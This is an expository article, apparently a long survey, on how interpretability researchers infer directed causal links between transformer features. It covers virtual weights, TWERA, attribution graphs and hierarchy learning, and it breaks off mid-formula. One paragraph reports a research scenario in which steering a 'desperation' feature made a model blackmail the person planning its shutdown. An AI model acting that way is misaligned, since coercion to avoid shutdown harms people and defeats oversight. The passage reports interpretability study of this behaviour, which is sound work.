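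The order of a transformer's layers rules out many possible causal links, because within one pass a later layer never affects an earlier one. If A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 8, B can't affect A, and if C is in layer 1, it can't lie on a causal path from A to B. If two units are in the same layer, all their coactivation must come from the text or from earlier layers. Layer order therefore helps establish the direction of causation, as spike timing does in the brain, but it is more reliable because it is fixed by the network's design and doesn't have to be measured.

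A unit in layer 8 can influence a unit in layer 3 only on later tokens, and only when the model writes its own text, because each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next step. Researchers can avoid this by recording the network while it reads existing text.

We still can't tell whether A in layer 3 causes B in layer 8, whether they share a common cause, or both. Although we can record every unit, we can't settle this by fixing everything upstream of A and checking whether B still varies with A. A trained network normally produces the same activations for the same input, so A can't vary once everything upstream of it is fixed. In the three-graph example, A failed to fire on 10% of C's tokens, but in a real network other upstream units would account for those failures, and we would have to fix them too.

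Fixing only some of the upstream units would bring back the second common cause, and assuming a simple formula for how B depends on the rest would bring back the kind of error that Das and Fiete describe. Complete recordings of a network can therefore leave its causal effects undetermined. To measure the effect of A from the network's behaviour, researchers have to set A to a value that the network wouldn't have given it.

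The most common source of ambiguity is probably a shared upstream cause. Every unit in a language model depends on the same text, and the text's language, topic, format and position can each affect thousands of units at once. Clarke and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma-2-2B, where many features fire together on the opening marker.

The residual stream adds a difficulty that is peculiar to transformers. Suppose an early layer writes a direction v, of length 1, into the stream with strength 4 whenever the text mentions China. Write h₅ and h₈ for the stream after layers 5 and 8. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so

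v · h₈ = v · h₅ + v · (what layers 6 to 8 add)

If those layers add nothing along v, both dot products are 4. An SAE for layer 5 and another for layer 8 may each learn a feature that reads v, and these features will fire on the same tokens with the same strength. The residual stream has carried the information forward without layers 6 to 8 computing anything about China, even though the layer order suggests that the earlier feature causes the later one.

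Ablation alone doesn't show what causes what, because the result depends on the kind of unit ablated. Ablating the SAE feature in layer 5 means subtracting 4v from the stream, which also silences the feature in layer 8. A neuron in layer 5 that reads v and writes in a perpendicular direction may fire on the same tokens as the SAE feature, but silencing it leaves v in the stream. The feature in layer 8 then fires as before, unless a later layer uses the neuron's output to change the amount of v.

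Both experiments give correct results about causes, because an SAE feature represents part of the stream's contents, and later contents depend on earlier ones. But an arrow between two SAE features can represent either a real computation or information that simply persists, and researchers usually want to know which. The distinction matters most for groups that span many layers, such as the one for China.

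Silencing a unit can also make its influence look too small. Mueller and colleagues describe a common measure called the indirect effect, the difference between a measurement in a normal run and the same measurement after an intervention on one unit. If we silence A and measure B's rate, the indirect effect is 0.108 − 0.030 = 0.078 when A drives B and zero in the other two graphs. But it is also zero if another unit can drive B in A's place, as with the redundant weight components described earlier.

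Layer order is less useful for working out which causes which when we study groups rather than single units. Mueller and colleagues note that the full computation graph is too large to interpret directly, so researchers usually combine units into bigger nodes. Suppose one coactive group runs from layer 2 to layer 9 and another from layer 4 to layer 7. If a layer 2 unit in the first group drives a layer 4 unit in the second, and a layer 7 unit in the second drives a layer 9 unit in the first, then each group influences the other, even though no single unit is part of a loop.

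### Symmetric groups with arrows between them

One response, proposed in *Causal Event Networks* (Ramezani, 2026), is to treat coactivation within a group as having no direction and to represent causal effects with directed edges between groups. The paper is mainly about brains, and it ends with a theory of conscious experience that Ramezani calls conjectural. It mentions a precedent in statistics, the chain graph, which has undirected links within blocks of variables and arrows between blocks. A chain graph can describe a system whose variables keep influencing one another until they reach equilibrium.

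Ramezani defines coactivation much more narrowly than interpretability researchers do. Units coactivate only if they settle into a joint state through rapid mutual exchange, with no identifiable sender or receiver. Neurons that fire together because of a common drive don't count. If a group settles jointly, an input to any one member affects all the others. Ramezani therefore concludes that a single edge between two groups puts all of one before all of the other.

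Treating a group as one unit is reasonable if it meets the definition, but a coactivation score can't show whether it does. When C drives both A and B, their phi is 0.72, yet another input that changes A has no effect on B. A researcher who treated A and B as one group would wrongly conclude that everything that affects A also affects B.

The definition suggests a test in which silencing A should change B, and silencing B should change A. No two units in a transformer could meet this test in a single forward pass, because if one affects the other, the second cannot affect the first. Ramezani compares joint settling to attention in which every token can attend to every other, but in GPT-2 and most other language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The coactive groups described so far for language models are therefore not groups in Ramezani's sense.

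Ramezani built a network with 16,807 units and about 338,000 edges to test the design. The units belong to three classes, and edges join only units of different classes. Small attention blocks mix the activity of units that share a class and a cluster. The edges start without a direction and get one from the schedule by which the classes update one another. Their directions are therefore a design choice, and the method cannot recover them from recordings.

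The network was tested only on filling in missing parts of face photographs. Its average error over three runs was 1.453%, compared with 1.562% for a conventional image network called a U-Net. This is little evidence about coactivation, because a single run without the attention blocks did about as well, with an error of 1.4507% compared with 1.4506% for the run with attention that started from the same random seed. The run without attention was slightly better on two of the other three quality measures and slightly worse on the third.

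Ramezani had not expected the blocks to matter much, since a typical block mixes only three or four units and the blocks together contain 0.017% of the network's parameters. Ramezani acknowledges that the comparison with the U-Net doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring, because the two networks differ in several other ways. No experiment compared symmetric groups with directed ones, or checked whether a single edge into a group affects all its members.

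## Adding direction from the network's weights

Silencing units one at a time shows which units drive others, but a network with millions of features has too many pairs to test this way. In artificial networks, researchers can also examine the weights directly. If one feature adds something to the residual stream that a later feature responds to, the weights show a path from the earlier feature to the later one, and not the reverse.

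### The virtual weight

Take a feature s in an early layer and a feature t in a later one. Write d_s for the direction that s adds to the residual stream per unit of its activation, e_t for the direction that t reads, and M for the matrix of whatever lies between them. The virtual weight from s to t is

V_st = e_tᵀ M d_s

The weight is "virtual" because the network doesn't store it, so researchers calculate it from the weights the network does store. If the signal stays in the residual stream, M changes nothing and V_st is the dot product e_t · d_s. If an attention head carries the signal from one token to another, M is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and the result also depends on how strongly the head attends to the earlier token.

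Suppose the stream were only three numbers wide, with d_s = (2, 0, 1) and e_t = (0.5, 3, −0.2). The virtual weight would be 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so an activation of 5 in s would raise t's input by 4. The wires between neurons in GPT-2 small are calculated from the same dot product, rescaled to a cosine.

An arrow from s to t here represents the causal effect of s on t, which is how much t's input would change if s became more active and everything else stayed the same. The reverse product, e_s · d_t, is usually a different number, and no signal travels from t to s within one pass because t comes after s.

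This works better with transcoders than with SAEs, because an arrow between two SAE features may only mean that information has persisted in the stream. A transcoder feature describes what one block of neurons adds, so information that merely persists doesn't need a new feature in every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. The virtual weight then adds up everything s writes before t reads:

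V_st = e_t · Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ

where d_s^ℓ is what s writes at layer ℓ, and the sum runs from s's own layer to the one before t's.

### Large weights between unrelated features

A large virtual weight does not necessarily indicate an important connection. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also checked a sample of 1,000 features for coactivation over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that never fired together. Such connections have no effect on how the network processes ordinary text.

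The likely cause is superposition. Because features have to share directions in the residual stream, some read a little of what unrelated features write. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports a clear case. Its transformer has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. With that few dimensions, about eight of the nearly 17 million input-output token pairs would have a cosine similarity above 0.3 by chance.

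The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight remains because other paths nearly always override it, so training does little to remove it.

A weight can also be misleading because another path cancels it. One feature in the same model fires strongly only on line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is one of many weak ones. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects add up to a nearly constant amount. Anyone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

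Raw virtual weights are sometimes informative. In the same model, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text are for pieces of Chinese characters. But a researcher can't tell from a weight's size whether it is informative or misleading.

### Weighting the arrows by coactivation

One remedy is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

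For text in general, they multiplied each virtual weight by a coactivation statistic. Write a_i for the activation of the earlier feature, a_j for that of the later one, and E for an average over tokens. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] V_ij

where 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average amount that i contributes to j through the residual stream, counting only tokens on which j fires. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which j fires strongly, because weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main meaning:

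TWERA_ij = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) V_ij

The fraction is the average activation of i, weighted by how active j is.

Suppose a feature for lawsuits fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, always with an activation of 2. Five later features have an activation of 1 whenever they fire:

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Tokens on which it fires | Shared with "lawsuits" | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
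| Polish surnames | 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Football transfers | 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Verdicts | 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Formal prose | 0.05 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Plaintiffs | 0.05 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

For verdicts, E[a_i a_j] is 4,000 × 2 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 0.008 and E[a_j] is 0.005. Their ratio is 1.6, so TWERA is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Polish surnames rank first by raw weight, but both corrected scores remove them and rank verdicts first. ERA ranks formal prose second, mainly because that feature fires often. TWERA divides by the later feature's average activation, so formal prose drops below plaintiffs.

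The coactivation term E[a_i a_j] is the same in both directions, so the direction comes from the virtual weight. In principle, this deals with the common cause problem. If a hidden unit drives both A and B, and A writes nothing that B reads, then V_AB is zero and so is TWERA, however strongly A and B are correlated.

In practice, virtual weights are almost never exactly zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small ones had strong TWERA values, so the coactivation term was doing more than filtering out interference. In the table, plaintiffs outrank football transfers even though the virtual weight for plaintiffs is 20 times smaller, and courtroom vocabulary could easily be driving both "plaintiffs" and "lawsuits". A high TWERA is therefore better evidence of an effect when the virtual weight is also large.

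TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If an early feature completely suppresses a later one, the two never fire together, so their score is zero despite the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, describe features for familiar names that suppress "can't answer" features, which helps explain when a model declines a question and when it invents an answer. Both scores also ignore signals that reach the later feature through attention.

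Turner and colleagues' model was tiny enough for them to use a more direct measure. They estimated how much removing each virtual weight would change the output probabilities, which they call the weight's effectiveness, and the results were quite similar to those of ERA and TWERA. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Nearly all of the most effective weights improved the model's predictions.

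Good rankings don't make the whole network readable, though. Writing out every virtual weight turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, and in a random sample 47.6% of them helped on average. Any filter that reduces them to a short list of arrows will discard some useful ones. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features would solve this.

### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested whether TWERA helps predict what a feature does. They asked a model for the colour of grass, in one word. Two features from similar middle layers fired on the same token of the question. For each feature, the texts that activated it most were mostly computer code about the colour green, and the output tokens it directly promoted were nearly all words for green. By the usual methods of interpretation, the two features have the same meaning,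 and it would be reasonable to group them by coactivation.

When the researchers inhibited feature B, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting feature A changed nothing.

Feature A's strongest downstream connections by TWERA were to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, including features that predict the next digits of a code. Feature B's were to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". These connections suggested that A should matter for a question about hex codes. The researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, and inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

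This second experiment is more convincing because the connections suggested a new situation in which A would have an effect. Without it, one might have concluded that A fires but has no effect.

To see whether the method works more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, inhibiting just one of the features changed the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that one, and scored the ranking as

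(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random ranking averages 0.5. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, so that the correct one appeared in every position twice. The last column here converts the scores to an average place in a group of five:

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Place out of five |
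|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing, so they are a poor basis for assigning features to groups. Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the gain was modest. With all the information, the ranking covered only 29% of the distance from random to perfect.

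Ten groups is also a very small sample. If the correct feature in a single group moved from last place to first, the average would fall by about 0.1, which is more than the whole improvement from 0.457 to 0.381. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from direction, either. Goel and colleagues didn't try listing the later features with the highest coactivation alone, or those with the largest raw virtual weights alone. Feature A might have had many hex-code features among its coactive partners too. Testing those two lists would show whether combining coactivation and weights is better than using either alone.

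They also report a higher-stakes scenario in which an AI assistant learns it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised that this was a test and refused to take part. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features about discussing it. Steering that feature upwards made the model blackmail the person, while steering the others did not.

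### Attribution graphs for single prompts

ERA and TWERA average over many texts. To find out how a model arrived at its answer to one particular prompt, researchers can instead build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the prompt's tokens, and the likely outputs. A feature that is active on two tokens becomes two nodes. The directed edges again represent causal effects, but only for that prompt.

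Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing the model's blocks of neurons with their cross-layer transcoder. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time on test prompts of moderate difficulty. For each prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as constants. They also hold fixed how strongly each attention head attends to each token and the numbers by which the network rescales its residual stream. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly.

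With those quantities fixed, everything between two features is linear. The edge from s to t is

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w_st adds up the virtual weights of every path from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. Some paths run straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads, with each head's actual attention on the prompt as a multiplier. The edges into a feature, together with any constant terms, add up to its input.

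In a hypothetical model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, and −0.2 from the errors, for a total of 3. It fires only if its input exceeds 1.5. Silencing "Texas" lowers the input to 1, and the feature stops firing. Silencing "say a capital" lowers it to 1.8, so the feature still fires, but less strongly.

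"Dallas" may have little direct effect on "say Austin" but a large one through "Texas". To count such chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If P is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", that chain contributes 0.3. The researchers then remove nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

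Fixing the attention makes the edges easy to calculate, but it leaves out an important part of the explanation, which is why the heads attend where they do. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why any head attended there. An induction head is presumably responsible. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the right option, but not how it identified that option as right.

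### Checking the edges

The graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same output as the original model through different computations. Researchers therefore treat the graph's edges as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

One test used the sum 36 + 59. In the graph, one set of paths handles the last digit and another handles the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The features for the last digit of the answer changed, while those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact, as expected from the graph. When they instead suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not the 1 in 91, since 6 + 6 = 12.

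For a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the change in each later feature. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72. This is good evidence that the arrows usually point to real effects, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular arrow does.

Part of this agreement comes from the method. Because the interventions keep attention fixed, as the graph does, a direct edge is almost bound to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether indirect effects also hold, such as whether suppressing A reduces C when A excites B and B excites C. They often had to push features to negative values, not just to zero, before the output changed much. In the individual case studies, they usually picked the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

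They also made the same change in the replacement and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They agreed much less after further layers, which makes long chains of arrows less reliable than short ones.

The cross-layer design adds to this problem in a way that matters for grouping. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, a graph about Copenhagen and Denmark contained a path through seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer that write to many later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it can hide real computation. In the graph with ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the simpler graph does not show this.

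### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers can avoid the replacement's errors by tracing the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. Unlike transcoder features, neurons have nonlinear functions between their inputs and outputs, so the researchers replace each function with a fixed multiplier that gives the same result on the current prompt. For SiLU(z), for instance, they fix the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that multiplies z. The neurons in this model also multiply two sums together, so the method gives each sum half the credit. Otherwise the contributions would add up to twice the neuron's activation.

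The edge from neuron s to neuron t is then

A_st = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s

where the derivative measures how fast t's activation changes with s's when the multipliers are fixed. To keep only direct effects, the researchers block paths that pass through other neurons.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their contribution to the difference between the two verbs, kept the highest and set all the others to their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing only those 200 eliminated nearly all of it.

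Much of this success came from measuring a block's neurons before the network mixed them together and from using fixed multipliers. Earlier work had usually measured the block's output after mixing, and measuring the neurons beforehand made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The fixed multipliers also gave better results than the usual way of estimating contributions, which averages the derivative over many intermediate activations.

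Edges were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 strongest neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. Direct edges worked better than edges that also included indirect effects.

The method returned 257 neurons for the question about Dallas. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when the researchers suppressed "Texas", the model still named state capitals, but not Austin.

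They also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. On most of them, this was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

The six groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model. This is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. The steering results are stronger evidence, even though they chose the steering strength separately for each group.

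### Sorting hundreds of nodes into groups

Adding direction to the edges doesn't remove the need to group features. Even after pruning, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes do nearly the same thing. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word.

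People therefore sort the nodes by hand into groups with similar meanings, called supernodes. Which meanings count as similar depends on the prompt. In one prompt the model had to complete an acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group, and three features responded to "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers grouped the three because only the word's first letter, D, mattered there. They might have kept them apart in a text about watches. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their directions or by their edges, but no automatic method gave all the groups they needed.

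Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a full annotation can take one to two hours per graph. Several researchers have tried to automate annotation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what drives them and what they do. For each neuron they calculate how much each earlier token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token. Two neurons then have an input similarity p and an output similarity q, both cosines with negative values set to zero, and their overall similarity is

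S = 2pq / (p + q)

averaged over the prompts in which both appear. This is high only if both parts are. Two neurons with identical inputs and opposite effects have p = 1 and q = 0, so S is 0, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The formula thus combines response and effect, which produced very different groups in the digit classifiers described earlier. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups.

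With 64 groups for the questions about capitals, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects. A standard clustering algorithm applied directly to the combined input and output data produced groups in which 10.3% of pairs had entirely opposite effects. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating a group the system labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating most of the other groups individually had little effect.

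The same system found groups of neurons involved in a harmful answer. In one prompt, a user in a hurry has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave dangerous advice in 28% of its replies. Zeroing 13 neurons in a group that seemed to steer the model towards safety raised this to 88%. It also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, so the neurons probably had other functions too.

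*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) leaves the attribution graph's arrows unchanged and groups its features by how they respond to short prompts about the concepts involved. A language model writes these prompts. This method is similar to grouping features by ordinary coactivation, except that the inputs are chosen to separate the meanings that matter for one question.

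Patel and colleagues use the simplest method, in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. To compare these automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated, they gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to pick out the texts that activate the group's features. It was right 81.7% of the time for the automatic groups, 81.8% for the human groups and 54.7% for random groups. In a second test, the model had to pick out the group's features by their descriptions, and it scored 80.8% for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones, but this test favours a method that sorts features by their descriptions.

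They also ran the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure found in earlier work. The method also relies on the same kinds of description that failed to distinguish the two features for "green", so it would probably group them together, although only one makes the model say the word.

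## Directed graphs learned from recorded activations

Calculating arrows from the weights requires access to the weights and often a transcoder too. Some researchers instead fit directed graphs to recorded activations, the same data they use to find coactive groups. In such a graph, an arrow from feature A to feature B can mean three different things:

- Generality: A has a broader meaning that includes B's, as "sport" includes "tennis".
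- Prediction: knowing how active A is helps us guess how active B is.
- Effect: changing A changes B.

An edge in a directed graph can stand for generality, prediction or causal influence, and the choice can change how the same two features are connected. Suppose that a "tennis" feature fires on 100 tokens and a "sport" feature fires on 10,000, including those 100. An edge from general to specific points from "sport" to "tennis". A predictive edge points from "tennis" to "sport", because "tennis" predicts "sport" much better than the reverse: "sport" fires on every token where "tennis" does, while "tennis" fires on only 1% of the tokens where "sport" does. If both features belong to the same SAE, there is no causal edge, because neither feature affects the other.

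### Arrows from general to specific

An early method for finding generality was to compare how often features fire. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers. They looked for "feature families", each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children. For each pair of features, they counted the abstracts on which both fired and divided by the number on which one of them fired:

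share_ij = n_ij / n_i

For "tennis" and "sport", dividing by the count for "tennis" gives 100/100 = 1, and dividing by the count for "sport" gives 100/10,000 = 0.01. O'Neill and colleagues ignored values below 0.1, so the first value would keep this pair linked. The Jaccard index would probably miss the link.

They then kept the strongest links that connected the features without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature, the parent, to the rarer one. Removing the parents and repeating the process revealed smaller families inside the larger ones.

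The results often looked like topics and subtopics. In the astronomy SAEs, parents typically occurred with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children occurred with one another. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Given a short description of a family, a language model could also predict fairly well which abstracts would activate the family's features. This supports the grouping but doesn't test the direction of the arrows.

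The arrow's direction depends entirely on which feature fires more often, not on which is more general. In ordinary text, "dog" is much more common than "mammal". Suppose a "dog" feature fires on 10,000 sentences, a "mammal" feature fires on 500, and both fire on 100 of the same sentences. The overlap is 100/500 = 0.2, which passes the threshold, so the graph gets an arrow from "dog" to "mammal". In a zoology textbook, the arrow might run the other way.

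The threshold can also let in unrelated parents. A feature that fires on 20% of all inputs will, by chance, fire on about 20% of any other feature's inputs, a share of 0.2. The average feature in these SAEs fired on less than 1% of abstracts, so few features could have caused this problem, but each one that did could have gained many false children.

### Parents that merely occur with their children

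A stricter threshold reduces chance links but can't rule out association. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* drew an arrow only if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by how strongly the child fired. The SAEs came from vision models, so the inputs were images or parts of images.

Some of the resulting hierarchies made sense. One had a parent for birds, with a child for chickens that branched into roosters, hens and eggs. But an egg isn't a kind of chicken, so even this hierarchy mixes similarity with association. It also placed angels under birds, probably because they have wings. Another parent, "pool", had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The image model had learned from captions, which use the same word for a swimming pool and a game.

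Other links were plainly false. One parent responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky, but its children included features for the moon and for plants. The paper attributes this family to spurious co-occurrence. Photographs of the moon usually contain sky, so a parent that responds partly to sky could be active on nearly all of the moon feature's inputs.

The same paper proposes further requirements for a real parent and child. The child should be more specific than the parent, and children of the same parent should resemble one another. A parent should usually be active along with at least one of its children, and it should tend to fire more strongly when they do. The paper measures how specific a feature is by comparing the images that activate it, assuming that images of a narrow concept are more alike than images of a broad one. On an existing hierarchy of image categories, this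 measure put 94% of parent-child pairs in the right order. This makes it a better guide to generality than frequency alone, at least for images.

The requirements about activity can hold without the requirements about meaning. One SAE design has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each, and a child can fire only if its parent does, so parents and children were active together as required. But by the paper's measure, the children were nearly always less specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning.

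Absorption can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real parent. The paper also describes a milder form in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. This happened in a substantial number of families in every SAE design that yielded a useful graph. Recording only whether each feature is on or off would miss it.

### Testing all of a feature's parents together

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, cite these false links as a reason not to build a hierarchy one pair at a time. Their Adaptive Graph SAE instead evaluates whole sets of parents. A feature for people who bring legal appeals, for example, might need one parent for appeals and another for parties to a lawsuit. Testing each pair separately could miss that the two parents matter together.

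For a child c and a proposed set of parents P, they compare what the child adds to the SAE's reconstruction with what the parents add:

S(c, P) = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ_{p∈P} z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

Here z is a feature's activation, d is its unit-length decoder direction, and E is an average over inputs on which the child fires. A score of 1 means the parents' contributions add up exactly to the child's.

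If the child has an activation of 1 and points halfway between two perpendicular parents, each with an activation of about 0.71, the parents score 1 together and 0.5 individually. A parent that always fires with the child, also at 1, but points perpendicular to it scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for having no parents. A sky feature active on every picture of the moon could fail in this way.

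A set of parents must meet three conditions. First, all its members must usually be active when the child is. Second, its score must be high enough and must exceed by some margin the score of every smaller set within it, including the empty set, and of every competing set of the same size. Third, the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which excludes copies. The method then accepts sets in order from the highest score down, skipping any that would create a loop.

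The resulting graph also guides further training of the SAE. One step takes any part of a child feature's direction that belongs to its parents and returns it to them, which reduces absorption. After each round, the method rebuilds the whole graph from the revised features.

Shen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. The method recovered every set of parents and rejected all 32 false sets designed to look plausible, including some based only on correlation. The best existing method recovered 10 of the 24 sets, eight of which were for features with no parents.

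In Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 of about 30,700 features had at least one parent, and 1,670 of these had more than one. One child responded to mentions of appellants and had three parents, for appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. The child fired on 484 tokens and all three parents fired together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. The arrows here can also be read as predictions, because the three parents together almost determine whether the child fires.

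To check the links more generally, the researchers used new text and a language model that judged whether the features' descriptions fitted a broad-to-narrow relation. They compared the method with a similar search for parents in an ordinary SAE:

| Share of links that passed | Adaptive Graph SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| One parent: still predictive on new text | 99.8% | 71.5% |
| One parent: meanings fit | 76.9% | 69.1% |
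| Several parents: still predictive on new text | 97.0% | 32.6% |
| Several parents: meanings fit | 75.0% | 58.3% |

The methods differ much more on the prediction test than on the judgments of meaning. This is unsurprising, since training favors features that meet criteria close to those in the prediction test. The judgments of meaning played no part in training, so they are probably the fairer comparison. The new method does better on them, especially for features with several parents, but about a quarter of its links still fail.

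The directional test may also exclude some real relations. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE features for one concept often point in different directions, and a parent that points away from its child scores badly on the test even when their meanings are closely related.

### Predicting concepts from other concepts

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, wanted arrows that show how concepts interact while a model reasons. They used GPT-2 Medium and 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests, and made a separate graph for each test:

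1. Average the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens in a question.
2. Train an SAE on these averages, with 256 features, or "concepts", of which exactly 13 are active per question.
3. Keep the 64 concepts that are active most often, and put their activations in a table C, with one row per question and one column per concept.
4. Find a table of weights W that predicts each concept from the others, so that C ≈ CW.

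The entry W_ij is the weight of the arrow from concept i to concept j. To find W, they minimise

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁ Σ|W_ij| + λ₂ h(W)

with no concept allowed to predict itself. The middle term pushes most weights to zero, as in the LASSO. The last term penalises loops:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

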